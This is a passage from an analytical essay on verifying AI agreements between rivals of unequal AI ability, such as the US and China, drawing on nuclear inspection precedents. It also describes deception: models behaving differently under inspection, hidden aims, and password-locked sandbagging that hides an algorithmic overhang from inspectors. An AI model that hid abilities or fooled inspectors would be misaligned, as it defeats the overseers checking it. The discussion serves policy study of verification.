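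Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it make any. From 2007, the two governments studied whether Norwegian inspectors could still confirm that Britain was dismantling a warhead. They swapped roles for a 2009 exercise in Norway. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed host, with a mock warhead containing radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They held another exercise in Britain the next year.

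The inspectors couldn't see the warhead or the full radiation readings, which would have revealed something about its design. So the two countries jointly built an information barrier, a detector that compares the radiation from a sealed container with an agreed standard and then shows only a green or red light. To make such a device trustworthy, designers often build several identical copies from simple parts. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and can take another apart, so the host can't rig one without risking discovery.

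The exercises are encouraging for a lagging state, since people who knew little about warheads could check something about one. But the barrier's designers knew in advance what signal plutonium gives off, whereas nobody knows what a hidden aim in a frontier model looks like. A red team would also learn too little from a green or red light, because its members improve an attack by reading the model's answers and seeing which attempts came close. Unlike a warhead, a model may behave differently under inspection.

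One problem from warhead inspections does carry over to AI. Inspectors could follow a sealed container through every stage of dismantlement, but they had trouble knowing whether it had held a real warhead. AI inspectors would have similar trouble knowing whether the model they were testing was the one the company sells.

Britain and Norway are also allies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovating Verification* describes a two-year project that likewise brought together countries with and without nuclear weapons. More than 40 experts took part, and the partner governments (the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden) are all friendly with one another.

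In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, actual rivals measured each other's nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Reagan administration suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit and didn't trust estimates from distant seismometers. It preferred to measure explosions with a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets favoured seismic measurements. In August a Soviet team went to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan.

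A cable that close to a bomb could pick up secrets about its design. The verification protocol the two countries signed in 1990 therefore let the host block signals unrelated to the explosion's power. It also required inspectors to bring two sets of equipment, so that the host could choose one for the measurement and examine the other. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

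The two sides disagreed about instruments but knew roughly the same amount about nuclear explosions. Each had set off hundreds and could judge whether a reading made sense. A lagging state has no such experience with models better than its own. The inspectors also had to agree on only one number, the size of the blast, while a red team has to search for flaws that nobody has described.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, comes closer to dealing with inequality. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the inspecting country may use only certified sensors with a set resolution, and that the host may examine the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. A country with poor satellites therefore gets the same pictures as one with excellent satellites. Rivals could similarly equalize red-teaming by limiting both sides to one agreed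 set of attacks. But while a photograph sharp enough to show a tank is equally useful to every country, an agreed set of attacks would gradually stop working as developers prepared for it.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They judge that researching verification methods and writing common protocols are less risky in these ways than sharing infrastructure and running joint evaluations. A joint evaluation may require access to the other side's models and systems, whereas a protocol mostly records what both sides already know.

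They add that elicitation techniques are particularly sensitive, because a method that brings out a model's full ability for a test may also improve the model. Telling models to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built it into their products. Evaluators can avoid the problem by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as whether a model gives biased or false answers.

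This supports the fifth premise more than the technical evidence does. Governments have the strongest reasons to withhold the help that would most improve a lagging state's detection power, which includes good elicitation methods, expert attacks on dangerous subjects and close access to the target. The help they can comfortably share, such as testing software and reporting standards, would help the lagging state run a competent test but wouldn't make it much better at finding well-hidden flaws.

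The leader may sometimes gain by helping, though. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of its permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to a clear common interest in preventing accidents and to designs simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A method for noticing that an agent has left its test environment might meet both conditions today, but a universal jailbreak for biology questions would not.

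American, Chinese and European researchers are already working on the less sensitive part. Their paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into claims that can be checked. It describes verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with rules that let governments close the gaps quickly if they later find the political will.

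Panda and McKeon think politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same for AI. They want governments to prepare the technical work before a political opening appears, and they propose an expert verification exchange. They also think AI researchers and nuclear verification specialists should talk to each other far more than they do.

Rivals could begin an exchange with an AI counterpart to the 1988 experiment. American and Chinese teams could each plant flaws in copies of the same open-weight model, swap the copies and see how many of the other side's flaws they find. Neither government would have to expose a frontier model. Both would see firsthand how well the testers detect flaws, although only planted flaws in a model weaker than the ones that worry them. The lagging state might still hesitate, because the results would also show the leading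 state which flaws the lagging state's testers tend to miss.

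## What uneven testing ability does to an agreement between rivals

In a swap of planted flaws, both teams would work on versions of the same model. If the two countries inspected each other's best models instead, the American team would have the easier job, because it would be testing models weaker than its own.

### What each side would gain

American testers can already attack many of China's best models by downloading the weights, so an agreement would give them new access only to models that Chinese companies keep closed or have yet to release. Chinese testers would gain much more access, but they would learn less from each test than American testers would, especially about whether a model has hidden aims.

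The United States would be opening its best models to a rival and getting little in return that it can't already get. Its main gain would be a chance to reassure Beijing, but a clean report would do that only if Beijing thought its own inspectors were skilled enough to be trusted. A leading state should therefore want competent inspectors if it keeps its promises and weak ones if it cheats.

A host's willingness to help can be evidence of whether it is cheating. Suppose 80% of honest hosts would let the visitors read the safety monitor's reasoning, but only 40% of cheating hosts would. If the visitors initially put the probability of cheating at 50%, it falls to 33% when the host agrees and rises to 75% when it refuses. If honest hosts refuse as often as cheating ones, to protect their secrets, the answer is not evidence either way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp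 and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate. An AI agreement could allow the same presumption if it listed in advance what the host has to provide.

The two states' promises would also be unequal. Suppose both agree not to release a model that can take over a fully updated browser by itself. If only the leading state has such a model, the lagging state gives up nothing at first, and its promise is easy to check. The leading state has to hold back a model it already has, and its promise is hard to check. The lagging state can accept this until its own companies can build such a model. It then has to restrain them without knowing whether the leading state is doing the same. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the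 other is also constrained.

### When a lagging state would still sign

Weak inspectors can deter cheating if getting caught is expensive enough. Say that a host gains g by cheating undetected and loses c if the inspectors catch it, which they do with probability d. Cheating then pays on average only if

d < g / (g + c).

A detection power of 0.2 is enough to deter cheating if the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from cheating, but inspectors need 0.8 if the loss is only a quarter of the gain.

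A lagging state may have trouble punishing violations as well as detecting them. The penalties that Baker and colleagues list include sanctions, export controls and withdrawing security guarantees, and a leading state can usually inflict more of these than it suffers. China could retaliate, for example by restricting exports of rare earths, but a small country mostly couldn't. It helps that anyone can replay a jailbreak, because the leading state would then have to answer to its allies and customers too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator.

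If the lag is short, the visitors can test the model again once their red team has caught up. At release, the host could give them a fingerprint of the model, a short string computed from the weights that changes if any weight does. When the visitors returned, they could use it to confirm that they were testing the same weights on the host's machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for training algorithms, which a developer would have to submit to tests that nobody has invented yet. Anyone planning to cheat would have to expect to be caught later or to face the embarrassment of refusing the test.

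The longer the lag before a test, the less the test deters. After three years, the host will probably have retired the model, and the officials who approved it may have left office.

The lagging state might also want only a modest agreement. Experts whom Lim and Kok cite see room for cooperation on crisis management and shared weaknesses in cybersecurity. An incident alert system doesn't require a red team, and a country whose hospitals are under attack can usually detect that itself. But the lagging state would learn of near misses inside American companies only if the Americans chose to report them. The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

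A country that is years behind might sign for other reasons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members use the technology peacefully, and suggests that an AI agreement could do the same. A poor country might accept a promise it can't check in return for access to good models. But if the leading state had promised its best model, the country would struggle to tell whether a better one existed.

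### Whether the important pairs are the unequal ones

The fourth premise is that verification matters most between unequal rivals. If so, testing fails in exactly the pairs that need it.

Two states need to verify a mutual promise when they distrust each other and each wants the other to hold back. Britain and the United States are very unequal in AI, but they trust each other, so they have less need for verification. Washington would have little to ask of a hostile country with no AI industry, since that country can't yet build the models in question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and strong protection of its models' weights, it could control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while, and might not need an international agreement.

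A leading state has most reason to seek mutual restraint when its rival is close enough to overtake it, which is also when the rival's testers are most capable. Assuming a large gap in testing ability is therefore misleading for this kind of agreement. The United States and China, the pair that matters most today, are months apart, and a Chinese team with the same access would probably find most of the jailbreaks an American team would. It would do worse at finding hidden aims, but American testers aren't good at that either. Part of the remaining gap is experience. The Carnegie Endowment says technical research on frontier AI safety has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China, and treats this as a reason to share approaches to testing.

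Rivals that are years apart in AI differ less than one might expect in the models they can use for red-teaming, because both can download the same open weights. But the lagging state has fewer trained testers and less to bargain with, and it can't put off retesting until it has caught up.

Russia is probably the best example in support of the premise. It is far behind the United States in AI but equal to it in nuclear weapons. If Moscow came to believe that American AI could find its missile submarines, it might put its forces on higher alert, and Washington would then have a strong reason to reassure it. Verification would be very difficult, mainly because an inspector would see too much of the weapon, rather than because Russia lags in AI. For that reason, Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of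 serious preparation.

The premise also describes small countries fairly well. They may have much to fear from a dangerous American or Chinese model and almost no say in whether it is released. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the great powers to watch each other, since each wants to catch the other. That would protect a small country from dangers that worry both great powers, but not from a model that both are content to release and that harms only the small country.

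A rival could also catch up suddenly by stealing the weights of the best American model. It would then have an attacking model as capable as its target, and it could test the target without permission. After such a theft, the United States would urgently want promises from a state it had considered safely behind.

### If the lead widens

AI does a growing share of AI research, and the companies with the best models may benefit most. If their research speeds up more than everyone else's, a lag of a few months could become a much larger capability gap.

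The table shows the length of the longest hacking task the lagging side's best model could handle, as a share of the longest the leader's best model could handle, at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026 and at a faster pace.

| Doubling time | 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 55% | 31% | 3% |
| 2 months | 25% | 6% | 0.02% |

These figures assume that both sides speed up together, so the lag in months stays the same. If only the leader sped up, a rival that started four months behind would be able to handle tasks only about 5% as long as the leader's after one year. Open-weight models would not help the rival if their developers had also fallen behind.

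Some kinds of testing would fail before others. Inspectors could still count misbehaviour and have a computer check exploits long after they could no longer stage a convincing scenario or judge whether a low score was suspicious. The wait before a delayed test could also become too long for the test to be useful.

The leading state's testers would have a milder version of the same problem. If each new model were far better than the last, they would also be testing it with weaker tools, and their human experts would be no better than anyone else's. Both governments might then be unable to tell whether the newest American model was safe, and improving the Chinese team would solve only part of the problem.

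The measured lags have not widened steadily so far, but they are counted from a model's release, so a lead could grow inside a company for months before the measurements showed it. IFP, an American think tank, wants frontier companies to publish information about trends in the automation of AI research, and Congress to pass legislation on transparency about how the companies manage the risks of that automation. It also recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. Beijing could read whatever the companies published, which would give it a better idea of how long its own testers could keep up.

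If the lead widens, states have a reason to negotiate early, while the lagging side can still test. Some alternatives to testing also take years to build. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

### Checks that do not depend on a model's behaviour

An agreement doesn't have to promise anything about how a model behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the number of operations used to train a model and enforce the limit by tracking AI chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists other rules the two countries might agree on, such as keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring.

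Baker and colleagues break the verification of any such agreement into four claims:

- the models and outputs that a state declares were produced in the way it says
- those models pass whatever tests the agreement requires
- known data centres have no large undeclared uses
- there are no large hidden data centres.

Red-teaming only checks whether the declared models pass their tests, so even a perfect red team can't catch a model that the host hasn't declared. But the other checks can't make up for a weak red team. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching any other violation and a 30% chance of catching a dangerous model that passes its tests, a sensible cheater will declare a dangerous model that can pass.

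Adding checks helps when they cover the same violation, because a cheater then has to get past all of them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four claims. The layers use security features in the AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Shih and colleagues divide verification into approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They call these approaches complementary and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. The mechanisms also vary in how much a lag in AI would hinder inspectors.

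| Check | What inspectors need to be good at | Effect of a lag in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, visiting data centres | Physical inspection, tracing supply chains | Almost none |
| Network taps, power sensors | Electronics, recognising AI workloads | Some, if the host uses unfamiliar methods |
| Records signed by the chips | Hardware security | Little |
| Interviews, whistleblowers | Knowing what to ask, protecting sources | Little |
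| Spying | Espionage | Little |
| Testing the model | Elicitation, attacks, judging answers | Large for hidden aims |

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. A Chinese inspector can count American chips as well as an American can. Such inspections resemble older arms control under the INF Treaty, whose inspectors told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that such measurements have objective standards, while there is no comparable way of detecting harm from AI in advance.

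Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A state might promise to use a data centre only to run existing models, not to train new ones. The blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three measures, any one of which would make its author confident that such a promise was substantially slowing training. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. The author knows of no prototype that achieves any of the three.

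Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that pilots of verification equipment are under way. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds this equipment, so it has an interest in the idea. It is testing a system that recomputes results from a rack of chips to check what they ran. A startup called Lucid Computing has a government-funded red team attacking its verification hardware. China could set up a similar team without having a frontier model, because the team would be testing hardware.

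Checking a proof takes even less skill. If a chip signs the fingerprint of the model it is running, an inspector can compare it with the fingerprint of the model that passed the tests. This would stop a host from showing visitors one model and selling another. But the inspector has to trust the chip, and China would have reason to doubt one designed by an American company. Baker and colleagues treat untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for any US-China arrangement. To solve it, a state needs people who can take chips apart and look for tampering, which is a different skill from building good models. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module despite its high official certification.

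A lagging state can use human sources without matching the leader's technical ability, but it needs enough of them. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini, and any of them might tell an inspector about a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers. Automation might also widen the lead, so the lagging state could have fewer people to question as it falls further behind.

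### What counting chips cannot show

Staying under a limit on training does not show that a model is safe. Such a model could still help someone make a nerve agent, and one that exceeds the limit could be harmless. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only sometimes a useful proxy for risk. Baker and colleagues likewise say that a limit on operations may not achieve an aim such as preventing harmful capabilities, and they leave the quality of the tests out of their scope.

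The reply is right about any promise about behaviour. Scher and Thiergart say that a trustworthy test of a foreign model has to use the right model, keep both sides' secrets and measure what it is supposed to measure. They consider the first two requirements nearly solved in theory, at least for simple tests, although existing chips may not be secure enough. The third is a long scientific project, and one of the problems they list is that testers who lack resources or access may fail to bring out a model's full ability. Harack and colleagues add that any test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding new abilities for months after a release.

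Protecting secrets may also make the lag matter more. Harack and colleagues compare automated tests, which reveal little to either side, with human inspectors, who can follow up a suspicious result but can't forget what they have seen. A host will prefer automation. But a lagging state's best asset may be its physicists and virologists, and a program written in advance can use only part of what they know. An AI auditor could adapt its questions and then have its memory wiped, but the lagging state's auditor would be weaker than the model it was testing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might build an "evaluations bot" together that both trust. They also mention inspectors who live on site with limited contact with home, which would keep the experts involved.

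A lag can weaken even a limit on computing power. Anyone can check that a company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but somebody first has to decide that 10²⁶ is low enough. Suppose Chinese scientists conclude from public methods that no model trained within that limit could be dangerous. If an American company has a secret method that is five times as efficient, it can obey the limit and still train a model as capable as one that would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations with public methods.

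Harack and colleagues call this an algorithmic overhang and explain how a host could hide it. As in the sandbagging game, the company would lock the extra ability behind a password, and in tests the model would do about as well as outsiders expect for its size. Inspectors who knew the best current methods might notice it was too weak, but inspectors from a country behind in algorithms would see nothing odd. Harack and colleagues suggest setting the limit below the smallest model that anyone believes could be dangerous. Inspectors could also have the host's code train small models on known data, to see how quickly they improve with size. Third parties could also advance public methods until little overhang remains, although that would help everyone build more capable models.

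Counting chips can still make red-teaming more useful, both by giving inspectors some confidence that no larger model is hidden elsewhere and by slowing the leader down. If an agreement forbade a bigger training run until nine months after the last model's release, a rival six months behind would have three months to test that model with equally capable attackers before the next run began. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development deliberately.

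The parties would eventually have to decide whether to lift the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers agreements that relax once some condition is met, and warns that even a clearly defined condition may be hard to prove with evidence every signatory trusts. If the condition is that developers have learned to make more capable models safe, the leading state will probably be the first to claim this. The lagging state would then have to test the leading state's models or trust the claim.
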